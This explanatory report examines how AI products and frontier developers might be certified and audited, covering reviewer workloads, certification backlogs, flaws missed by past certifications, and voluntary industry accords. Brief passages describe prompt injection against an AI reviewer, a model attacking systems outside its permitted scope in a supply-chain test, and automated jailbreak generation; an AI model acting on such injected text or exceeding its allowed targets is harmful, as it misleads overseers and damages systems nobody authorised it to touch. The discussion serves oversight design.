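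Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes what led to the dismissals. In September a news site published details of a technique in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had contracted for the investigation.

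The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, without any details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first.
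- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.
- OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also says that using Signal was against its rules but wasn't the only reason.

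All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss staff who leak its secrets, and it may have reasons not to discuss individual employees in public.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared and to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also mentions two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. An auditor would want to hear from such employees.

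OpenAI's new assessors may find this difficult. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also says there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

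Some limits on these conversations are reasonable, because one careless remark could reveal a valuable design. But an employee who has to guess the limits will probably say nothing, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with such groups. A law that requires audits could set clear rules for every developer by listing the secrets employees must keep and forbidding companies from punishing them for answering an auditor's questions about anything else.

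## Whether expert review can be scaled

Independent reviewers with full access to a developer's records still have only so many working hours. The number of experts a certification scheme needs depends on how many products it covers, how long each review takes and how often the products change:

experts needed = N × h × (1 + u × f) / H

There are N products, and a full review of one takes h hours. Each product needs u re-reviews a year, each taking a fraction f of that time, and an expert can spend H hours a year on reviews.

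Suppose a country wants to certify 1,000 AI products. A full review takes 800 hours, each product also needs four 200-hour re-reviews a year, and an expert works 1,500 hours a year. The scheme then needs 1,000 × (800 + 4 × 200) / 1,500, or about 1,070 experts. These inputs are all assumptions, but one can use the formula to see which of them matter most.

With four re-reviews a year, updates take as much work as the full reviews. With more frequent updates, they take nearly all of it:

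| Re-reviews a year | Experts needed | Share of the work spent on updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 | 20% |
| 4 | 1,070 | 50% |
| 12 | 2,130 | 75% |
| 52 | 7,470 | 93% |
| 365 | 49,200 | 99% |

For products that change weekly, halving the time for each re-review would reduce the number of experts needed by 46%, compared with less than 4% for halving the time for the full review. To review weekly updates with the original 1,070 experts, the scheme would have to cut each re-review from 200 hours to about 15. This is another reason to tie each claim to the parts of the product it depends on, so that reviewers can repeat only the tests that an update affects.

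The formula assumes every product gets a full review every year. If a full review stayed valid for five years, as an EUCC certificate can, the scheme would need 640 experts with four re-reviews per product each year, and re-reviewing updates would take five-sixths of their time.

The formula also leaves out the certification body's staff, who check the reviewers' work. If they spent 40 hours on each full review and 10 on each re-review, 1,000 products would require 53 staff. A body with 20 staff could handle only 375 products a year, however many laboratories were available. In the United States, two large schemes have had serious backlogs at this stage.

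### Costs and queues

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They expect automation to lower these costs, but say auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

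The maker of the hospital's agent was quoted $200,000 for an 800-hour review, or $250 an hour. At that rate, a $1 million audit would take 4,000 hours. Auditing ten frontier developers once a year at AAL-2 would need about 27 experts, or about 130 if each audit cost $5 million. Frontier audits therefore need far fewer people than product certification, though those people need much rarer skills.

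The best public record of a certification queue comes from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the US and Canadian programme that certifies cryptographic modules, the parts of products that handle encryption. A private laboratory tests each module, and the CMVP then checks the laboratory's report. ABI Research, a market-research firm, estimates in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that certification under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. At the time, vendors were waiting almost two years for the CMVP to begin its review.

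In June 2022, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" at the CMVP. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The CMVP then decided to allow provisional validation for modules submitted before 2024, citing the length of the queue.

The queue has since become much shorter. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules. Only 13 of the 173 it named were waiting for their first review, and nine of those had joined in the previous month. The other four had waited between 11 and 16 months, but the CMVP may not have caused the delay. All four came from one manufacturer, and a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee.

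The whole process can be slow even when the wait for the first review is short. For 51 of the named modules, the laboratory still had to answer the reviewers' comments. One software vendor submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, the CMVP was still resolving comments on it, according to NIST's list, and many AI developers would have replaced their model by then.

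FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for US federal agencies, had a similar backlog. It had approved just over 350 services in 13 years, and its final reviews were taking more than a year at the start of the 2025 fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025). By September 2025, it had cut the average time to under 30 days and approved 131 services in a year through its traditional process. That average time covers only FedRAMP's final review, not the months a company may spend on preparation and outside assessment.

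The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, put the review time at about five weeks (GSA 2025) and attributed the improvement to a new automated process called FedRAMP 20x. The timing doesn't support this, because FedRAMP began moving staff to the backlog in December 2024, three months before it announced 20x, and only 13 services had passed through 20x by the end of September 2025.

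In Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, gave a simpler explanation for the backlog: at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of the programme's more than 80 staff worked on assessments. He moved almost everyone to that work, and the backlog was gone six months later.

FedRAMP also narrowed the final review. Its reviewers now check that agencies have the information they need to judge the risk, and no longer try to eliminate all risk themselves. This reduces h in the formula. The change may have been sensible, but agencies now have to make some of the judgements that FedRAMP used to make for them.

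### Self-assessment for low-risk products

The easiest way to reduce the workload is to exempt some products from outside review, as CERT-In does for its lowest risk tier. If 600 of the 1,000 products were exempt, the scheme would need about 430 experts.

The scheme would then have no independent evidence about the 600 products, not even that they belong in the low-risk group. If their makers had wrongly rated one in twenty as low-risk, 30 products that needed a review would never get one. Checking 60 randomly chosen ratings, at eight hours each, would take 480 hours, about a third of one expert's working year. These checks would find about three of the 30 mistakes, so their main value would be to make companies more careful about claiming the exemption.

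### Reviews with a fixed time budget

In a fixed-time review, the scheme sets in advance how long the evaluators will work. France's CSPN certificate and the European standard EN 17640 use this approach. The time limit makes prices and dates predictable, and it means the evaluators have to start with the attacks they consider most promising.

If the scheme allowed 200 hours (25 eight-hour days) for each product and scaled down the re-reviews to match, it would need about 270 experts. But shorter reviews would miss more weaknesses. If each product has one serious weakness, and evaluators find such weaknesses at a steady rate, after an average of 400 hours, the chance of missing it in h hours is e^(−h/400). That is 14% for an 800-hour review and 61% for a 200-hour one.

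With 270 experts, the scheme could do one of two things:

- It could give 250 products a full review. The evaluators would find about 216 of the weaknesses, and 34 products would be certified with an undiscovered one.
- It could give all 1,000 products a short review. The evaluators would find about 393 weaknesses, but 607 products would be certified with an undiscovered one.

Short reviews find more weaknesses per expert because evaluators tend to find the easy ones first. But each certificate is worth much less to a buyer, who may not know that the review was short. A fixed-time certificate should therefore state the hours spent on the review as prominently as the result.

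A fixed budget also gives simple and complicated products the same number of hours. Two hundred hours may be plenty for an assistant that drafts replies, but too little for an agent that can search records, send email and make payments. The scheme could allow more time for each extra permission, or the maker could narrow the review's scope, but that would leave more of the product untested.

### Reusing certificates for shared components

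Many AI products run on the same few models, so reviewers of different products may repeat each other's work. Suppose the 1,000 products run on a total of 20 models, and 300 of the 800 hours in each review are spent on tests that would give the same result for any product using the same model. If reviewers ran those tests once per model, the full reviews would take 506,000 hours instead of 800,000. If re-reviews were reduced in proportion, the scheme would need about 675 experts.

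A vendor can build a validated cryptographic module into its product without asking a laboratory to test the encryption again. FedRAMP also reuses reviews. In the 2025 fiscal year, it recorded 350 new cases in which an agency authorised a service based on an existing review, compared with 131 new authorisations under the traditional process.

When agencies can reuse each other's reviews, each has a reason to wait for another to do the first one. An industry group quoted by FedRAMP complained that several agencies sponsored no services and relied on other departments' work. FedRAMP 20x avoids this problem by letting companies apply without an agency sponsor.

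Companies may also dislike reusing existing assessments. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that no participant in the first 20x pilot wanted to reuse an assessment such as SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls. The recap doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that adapting an assessment written for different questions can take almost as much work as replacing it.

The greatest loss from certifying the parts of an AI product separately would be evidence about how they behave together. Separate certificates could miss a combined attack like the one CAISI found on ChatGPT Agent. Reusing certificates also spreads mistakes. If 50 products used each model, one bad model certificate would undermine 50 product certificates, and one new version of the model could suspend claims in all 50 on the same day. Reviewers would then have to retest all those products at once.

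### Reviewing a sample

A scheme could also review only a random sample of updates. If it carried out one in five of the quarterly re-reviews, it would need about 640 experts instead of 1,070.

Sampling works best against frequent problems. Suppose an agent has 52 updates in a year and three of them make one of its claims false. A reviewer who examines ten updates at random has a 48% chance of picking at least one of the three. Even if the reviewer finds one, customers may already have been using the faulty version for months.

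A random sample can show how reliable a developer's updates are on average, but the hospital needs to know about the version it is running. Sampling is therefore more useful to a regulator who wants to keep many developers careful than to a buyer who relies on one certificate. A scheme could run cheap automated tests on every update and have an expert review a random few.

### Automated evidence and FedRAMP 20x

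Under FedRAMP's traditional process, a company could submit hundreds or thousands of pages about how it met a long list of security controls, as FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes. Under 20x, the company shows how its practices meet a set of "Key Security Indicators", relying as far as possible on data its systems produce automatically. Agencies can then check the service's security in near real time instead of through a yearly report.

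Automated checking suits products that change often, because a machine can repeat a check after every update at almost no cost. For example, a program could confirm every hour that the hospital's agent has only its approved permissions. The value of f in the formula falls almost to zero for that check.

The measured review times are less impressive than the idea. In the first pilot, FedRAMP accepted submissions from 30 May 2025 and granted the first approvals in late July, so the fastest approvals took at most two months. It received 26 complete packages, more than it had expected, and had finished reviewing only 13 by the end of September. A government shutdown then stopped its meetings with companies until 13 November. The last submission had arrived on 18 August, so the other 13 companies waited at least 12 weeks.

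The second pilot covered services that needed stronger security. FedRAMP reported that it began on 18 November 2025 and received 14 qualifying submissions. The first approvals came on 6 March 2026, and six more had followed by 27 April. According to FedTech, each of the three companies in the first group had five or six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting. It would be much harder for a programme to offer this to thousands of companies than to three.

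The full process has only just started, and the results so far don't show whether FedRAMP can certify the thousands of services it wants to. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full certificate at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. By early November 2026, seven other products held a new entry-level certificate and nearly 100 were going through the process. The first entry-level certificate came more than 17 months after 20x was announced.

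Automation also moves some of the experts' work instead of removing it. If a program reports that every administrator uses two-factor login, somebody has to check that the program looks at every administrator, because an error in its code could make it wrongly report every hour that they all do. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when the outside assessor had examined the code behind each check and the company had clearly defined what counted as a failure.

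Automated checks work best on questions with definite answers, such as whether data is encrypted or who can log in. An agency therefore shouldn't treat Perplexity's certificate as evidence that its product resists hidden instructions.

FedRAMP has gone further by removing most of its re-reviews. Companies used to need approval for significant changes, and an industry group told the government that approval took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP is replacing approval requests with notifications, so a company can make a change within its authorised practices and tell its customers. This eliminates the delay, so customers get security fixes sooner. But no independent reviewer examines a change before it goes live, which would be a serious loss if the change were a new model in an agent that handles patient records.

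The cryptographic programme is trying a more cautious form of automation. NIST has published a draft plan under which laboratories would submit test evidence in a standard machine-readable format. The laboratories would still run the tests, so the plan mainly addresses the queue at the certification body.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do work that ordinary programs can't, such as inventing attacks or reading a thousand incident reports. Their strongest results so far are in finding weaknesses. For example, someone used o3 to find a flaw in Linux, and AISI's automated technique generates jailbreaks.

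On AISI's hardened network, a typical run in which GPT-6 Astra broke in cost less than two hours of an expert's time at $250 an hour. But GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, so a certification body that used it as its only reviewer would have missed the weaknesses, and repeating the test would only have made the body more confident that the network was secure.

When reviewers look for attacks, false alarms are much easier to correct than missed flaws. If an AI reviewer reports that it extracted a patient's record, a person can rerun the attack and see whether the record comes out, but if it finds nothing, there is nothing to rerun. A certification scheme could estimate what share of flaws an AI reviewer misses by planting known flaws in copies of a product. If the AI found 45 of 50 planted flaws, its miss rate would be about 10% for flaws of those kinds, but it could still miss every flaw of a kind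 that nobody had thought to plant.

AI could also save time on reviewing documents. Suppose an AI reviewer examines the 200 release decisions of the developer whose staff skipped the security review in 20 of them. If it flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 180, it will flag 27 decisions, 18 of them correctly. A person could then check 27 files instead of 200. The 173 unflagged decisions would still include two with skipped reviews, and a person who checked 50 of the 173 at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one.

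These error rates are invented, and a scheme would need to measure the real ones on its own documents. A single overall rate could also mislead, because an AI reviewer might be excellent at spotting a missing signature but poor at recognising a weak justification.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also analyse material that is too sensitive to show to human auditors and report only its conclusions. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the auditors couldn't check those conclusions against the original material. They would at least have to test the system beforehand on similar documents they were allowed to read.

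An AI reviewer also creates security problems of its own:

- A dishonest company could use prompt injection, with hidden text in its documents telling the reviewer to report that everything is in order.
- An AI system with permission to attack a product might attack something else, as Astra did in AISI's supply-chain test, so it needs strict limits on what it can reach.
- The company under review, or one of its competitors, may have built the reviewer's model. Using several models from different developers would help, although they may share some blind spots.

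People would therefore still have to set the boundary of the review, reproduce the serious findings and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They would also have to interview staff, who may be more willing to describe a colleague's shortcuts to a person they trust. AI could greatly reduce the hours spent searching for attacks and reading records, but it would save less time on these other tasks. If they took up half of an 800-hour review and AI did the rest without any expert time, the scheme would still need about 530 experts.

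### Immature standards and scarce skills

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they disagree about what a review involves. Assessors in FedRAMP's second 20x pilot were unsure how deeply and widely they had to test, and FedRAMP concluded that they needed more specific guidance. They were assessing cloud security, a field with years of experience. Criteria for AI are newer and often vaguer, so a scheme that doubled its number of laboratories now might mostly add to the disagreement about what counts as adequate.

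People with the right skills are also hard to find. FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk in September 2025, when it had nearly ten unfilled full-time positions and the government had frozen hiring. MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in one fiscal year. Waterman wanted about 43 staff for the next year but wasn't sure he could get them.

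In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Although 1,070 experts would be only about two per company, the roadmap says that independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market and face numerous barriers. Assurance also covers the trustworthiness of AI in general, so a firm may be good at checking a hiring tool for bias but have nobody who can attack an email agent.

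Organisations that specialise in testing frontier models are smaller still. METR's team inside Anthropic, for example, has six members. A review of a frontier developer also needs several specialities, such as biology, hardware security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when one organisation lacks some of the expertise. They also suggest that the field accredit people in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. Less experienced reviewers could then review simpler products while they learned.

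Cooling-off periods worsen the shortage of reviewers in the short term, because the people who best understand how a frontier developer protects its weights have often worked for one. Dropping the cooling-off periods would bring in more reviewers, but their findings would be less credible.

The UK government thought its assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach that size. If the number of qualified security reviewers grew at the same rate, a scheme that started with 200 would need more than six years to reach 1,070, and by then it would probably have far more than 1,000 products to review.

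## Whether certified products prove more secure

AI certificates are too new to show whether certified AI products suffer fewer attacks than others. Older kinds of security certification have a record of more than 20 years. That record is modest evidence that certified products are more secure, but it also includes serious flaws that dozens of expert reviews missed.

### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

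The largest body of statistics comes from a program that matches certificates with publicly known flaws. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used it to collect the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active. It then compared each certified product's maker, name and version with entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The program also collects certificates for cryptographic modules under the FIPS 140 standard, but the vulnerability statistics cover only the Common Criteria.

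About 7% of the certificates (362) had at least one known vulnerability. This figure doesn't measure the share of certified products that are flawed, because the program found a matching product entry for only 684 certificates. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 59% became public after the product's certification date, and the other 41% were already public. In those 41% of cases, the vendor may have patched the certified version, or the flaw may have been in a part that nobody examined, but the published documents often don't make clear which.

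The researchers then tested whether products with stricter certification had fewer or less severe flaws. In the table, −1 would mean that a higher grade always went with fewer or less severe flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the grade covers | Relationship with number of flaws | Relationship with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
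| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL had about as many known flaws as the rest, but their flaws were somewhat less severe. This is encouraging because one severe flaw can do more harm than several minor ones. But stricter reviews may not have caused the difference, since a simple device is easier to certify at a high level than an operating system and also has less code that can go wrong.

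The statistics also leave out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. This is a large gap, since smartcards held 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to a later study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

The last row of the table shows that makers with a higher grade for handling reported flaws had slightly more known flaws, possibly because they encourage reporting. Counting published flaws may therefore also make an open company look worse than a secretive one.

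The study compares certified products with each other, not with uncertified ones. It does show that the two groups have similar kinds of flaws. Buffer overflows and poor input checking, which are common in open-source software, were also the most common weaknesses in certified products.

An AI certification scheme could collect better evidence from the start. Each year, it could send one new set of hostile emails to both 50 certified agents and 50 similar uncertified ones, and publish how many in each group leaked a record. The results wouldn't depend on what vendors choose to report, although the more careful vendors might still be the ones that apply for certificates.

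### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most impressive figure in favour of certification concerns Cyber Essentials, a scheme the British government launched in 2014. It certifies that an organisation has basic protections, such as firewalls, against common online attacks. According to the NCSC, certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, a figure that comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited it in a speech as proof that the scheme works.

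An earlier NCSC figure showed that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims. According to CyberSmart (2024), they were compared with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. Using the same policy makes the comparison fairer, but the two groups may still differ in how careful they are.

Suppose a fifth of organisations are careful about security, and each year two in 1,000 of them make an insurance claim, compared with 30 in 1,000 of the others. If only careful organisations apply for certification, and few of them do, the certified group will make two claims per 1,000 organisations and the uncertified group about 24. Certified organisations would then make 92% fewer claims even if certification changed nothing.

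The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, less than 1%, held a certificate. Such a small group of volunteers could easily differ from the rest. An organisation that got its insurance free with a certificate might also forget that it could claim.

Cyber Essentials probably prevents some attacks, because the protections it requires are useful against common methods, but the claims data can't show how many. The government could find out by offering free certification to a random half of interested organisations and comparing the two halves a year later.

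Even a reliable figure would be limited evidence for expert review. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* (2024) describes the scheme's first level as a verified self-assessment. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* counted 27,027 certified organisations in the year to May 2023, but 8,407 certificates at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus. Roughly two-thirds of the organisations therefore had only the self-assessed certificate. If that certificate did reduce their claims, it would be a better argument for requiring a few basic protections than for months of expert testing.

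### ROCA

In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The secret keys that the chips generated for encryption and digital signatures followed a hidden mathematical pattern. An attacker could use this pattern to work out a secret key from the matching public key, without touching the chip.

*ROCA*, the page by the flaw's discoverers at CRoCS, reports that the flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation had been in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. Infineon's security chips for PCs were certified at EAL4. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* estimates that breaking a key of a common length would take one processor about 50 years, or 600 processors a month. Governments and criminal groups could obtain that much computing power.

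The researchers found the flaw by studying the keys that the chips produced. They told Infineon in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing, according to Entrust (2017). Microsoft, Google and other major vendors released updates during this time.

Estonia had less time. Its national identity cards, which people could use to vote online, contained the faulty chips. The *sec-certs* paper says an Austrian organisation warned EU members in June, but the warning named a company that built products on the chips, not the chips' manufacturer. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the government blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their digital certificates. Officials said they had found no evidence of identity theft.

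The ROCA flaw spread through reused components. *Chain of trust* found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on one chip with the faulty library, more than relied on any other certified product. Common Criteria documents name many of the certified components inside a product, so investigators can trace a flaw through them. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. An AI certificate should likewise name the exact model version, so that its holders can learn within hours that a flaw affects them.

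### EUCLEAK

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. The time taken by one step in signing a message varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes could recover the secret key and copy the device. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites.

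NinjaLab reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. According to details from the paper that a reader quoted on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), the evaluations took place between 2010 and 2024, with vulnerability analysis at VAN.4 for PC security chips and VAN.5, the highest grade, for the others.

The 80 reviews that missed the flaw were probably not independent. Janovsky and colleagues explain that a vendor can cite an earlier certificate for a component and show only that it uses the component correctly. Many of the reviews may therefore have relied on the same few examinations of the faulty code, and a buyer who counts certificates can easily overestimate how often anyone has examined it. If the reviews had been independent, the rule of three would suggest that each had less than a 4% chance of finding the flaw.

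Roche had an advantage that outside attackers usually lack. He found a similar card that let him run his own programs, used it to work out how Infineon's software behaved, and then moved on to the YubiKey. Official evaluators should have been in at least as good a position, since high-level evaluations give them access to the design and code.

Roche began reporting the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon confirmed in July that it had a tested patch, according to SC Media. The flawed software had certificates, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published. YubiKeys with new firmware were not affected because their maker had switched to its own software in May.

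A certified product can have a serious flaw and still be much safer than using nothing. NinjaLab still advises people to use the affected keys, because the attack requires physical access and costly equipment, and the keys protect against ordinary phishing.

### The allegations against Delve

Unlike the reviews of Infineon's chips, the security reports in a case from March 2026 may have involved little examination. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. A group of anonymous former customers calling itself DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved whatever they received.

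Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group relied on a leaked internal spreadsheet. The group claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and only the company's name and logo changed.

Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). Inc. reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. DevelopmentCorporate also reports that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on 28 March.

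Templates could explain identical descriptions of common controls. The more serious allegation is that an auditor's conclusion was written before anyone had done the tests, which using a template wouldn't justify. To judge that allegation, an investigator would need the dates of the tests and drafts as well as the finished reports.

Several AI companies, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to other providers. Their products may have been secure even if their reports were worthless, but their customers lost a reason to believe so. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

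### Why certified products fail

When someone breaks a certified product, the remedy depends on why the review missed the flaw. The flaw may have been outside the certified boundary, the reviewers may have lacked a method for finding it, or they may not have done the review properly.

A certificate's scope can exclude an obvious attack. According to *sec-certs*, the certification report for a network camera certified in Norway assumed that attackers couldn't connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the reviewers probably didn't test the network connection. Janovsky and colleagues also found vendors that responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product. More testing would have helped the camera's buyers only if the scheme had also required a wider scope.

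ROCA is the clearest example of a flaw that reviewers had no method to find. RSA (2017), a security company, said that researchers had only recently discovered the mathematical flaw in Infineon's approach. Reviewers in 2012 could have done everything the standard required and still passed the chips. The remedy is research, followed by a new review of old certificates whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack.

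If the allegations against Delve are true, nobody properly carried out the reviews behind its customers' reports. The remedy for such failures is to repeat a sample of reviews and change who chooses and pays the reviewers.

Some failures are hard to classify. EUCLEAK was a new attack, but by 2020 researchers had already published two timing flaws (TPM-Fail and Minerva) in certified products that made the same kind of signature. Later reviewers of Infineon's chips therefore knew what sort of flaw to look for. They may have lacked the right technique or trusted earlier results too much. In another case, described by Patel (2026) in *SoK*, researchers defeated a certified card-payment terminal using a method that required no new science but that the reviewers hadn't thought of. They cut a small hole in the terminal's case and attached a paperclip to a wire inside.

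Patel, a former Common Criteria evaluator, sorts failures into nine classes and traces seven of them to decisions by the product's maker, such as where to draw the boundary of the evaluation. He worked at one laboratory and doesn't claim to know how often each class occurs, so his list can't show which explanation is most common.

When a certified AI product proves insecure today, the most likely explanation is a flaw outside the boundary of what was certified. Many companies have only a certificate for their management system, not for the product. Even a product certificate may assume that the rented model ignores hostile instructions, as the camera's certificate assumed a safe network. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the review. Infineon's faulty software, by contrast, stayed in use for years, so reviewers had many chances to examine it.

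Under a stricter scheme, where a certificate has to cover how the current model responds to hostile input, most failures will probably happen because evaluators lack the methods they need. Patel points out that a traditional requirement is a list evaluators can check item by item, such as the encryption methods a device accepts. A trained model's behaviour isn't a list, and he considers it unclear what a requirement for it should state. Reviewers have missed flaws for years in chips with exact specifications, so they will miss more in models that nobody can fully specify.

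It is harder to estimate how common careless or dishonest reviews are, because they leave few public traces until someone leaks documents. They are more of a risk when a company promises a certificate within days. A buyer can often detect a boundary problem without a leak by comparing the certificate's scope and assumptions with how it plans to use the product. For example, the hospital could see from version 5.1's certificate that nobody had tested the calendar function, and leave it switched off.

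## Certification compared with policy based on trust

Expert reviewers have certified products with serious flaws, but that alone doesn't show that governments should do without certification, because the alternative is to trust developers' claims about their products' security, which can also fail.

### How trust-based policy works

A developer usually begins by publishing a safety framework that explains which dangers it will test its models for, which results would lead it to add safeguards, and how it will protect the model weights. It then tests its own models and publishes reports on them, such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Regulators and customers can compare the reports with the framework, but they can't check either against what happens inside the company.

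US presidents have contributed mainly by negotiating promises. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary government review of frontier models before their release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

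The latest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, under which each company promises to:

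- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive the findings and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The promise to use an outside auditor goes beyond trust alone, but the companies control most of the conditions of the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules. Still, one company could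 keep its promise by giving auditors three months inside the company, and another by giving them a week with a folder of documents.

The companies face no penalty for breaking the Accord, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, criticised the Accord for letting companies "define what counts as safety".

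After meeting US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders should soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not see what the auditors find, because none of the companies' four promises is to publish the findings.

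### Laws that require disclosure

Disclosure laws fall between trust and certification. California's SB 53 requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws turn a company's safety policy from a promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the policy.

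Dean Ball, who proposed the liability shield for certified developers, considers this freedom partly a strength, because nobody yet knows what the best standards are. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he is more worried that neither law provides a way to check whether companies follow their policies. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditing, where investors would have no way of knowing whether the number was right.

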